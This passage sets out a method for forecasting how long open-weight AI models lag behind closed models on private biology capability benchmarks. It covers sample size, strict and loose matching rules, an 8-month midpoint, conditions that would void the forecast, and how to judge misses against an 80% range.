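The forecast should use a test that has private questions and leaves room above the target score. Using only the text questions makes it possible to test every leading open-weight model. The standard error on 107 questions is nearly 5 points, so repeating the forecast on HPCT, MBCT and World Class Bio would help. To predict the size of the lag instead of a date, a forecaster could use SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index after correcting it for refusals.

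A strict matching rule gives later dates than a loose one, but it is easier to settle because nobody has to argue about statistical significance. A careful forecaster could also estimate when an open-weight model will first be not significantly worse on the same questions.

The range in the example is a judgement. Six months is a reasonable estimate of the current lag, but the midpoint of the range is eight months because the wait for open-weight models to match a particular closed model is usually longer than the measured lag. Open-weight releases tend to jump past the old closed model, and evaluators then measure the lag at the new release's higher level. The waits for o3 and GPT-5 were nine and eight months. The limits of 3 and 14 months allow for a result as quick as the one on MBCT or slower than the one on World Class Bio.

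A forecaster should choose only a few conditions that would void a forecast, and write them down before the result is known. Otherwise almost any miss can be blamed on an unusual event. If Alibaba and Moonshot both stopped publishing weights, the example forecast would become void only if DeepSeek or Zhipu AI stopped too. A new training method is not one of the conditions, because the range is wide partly to allow for one.

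One miss proves little, since an 80% range should miss one time in five. Three or more misses in four such forecasts would be better evidence that the method was wrong, since that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the forecasts were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because one very good open-weight model could settle all four on the same day.
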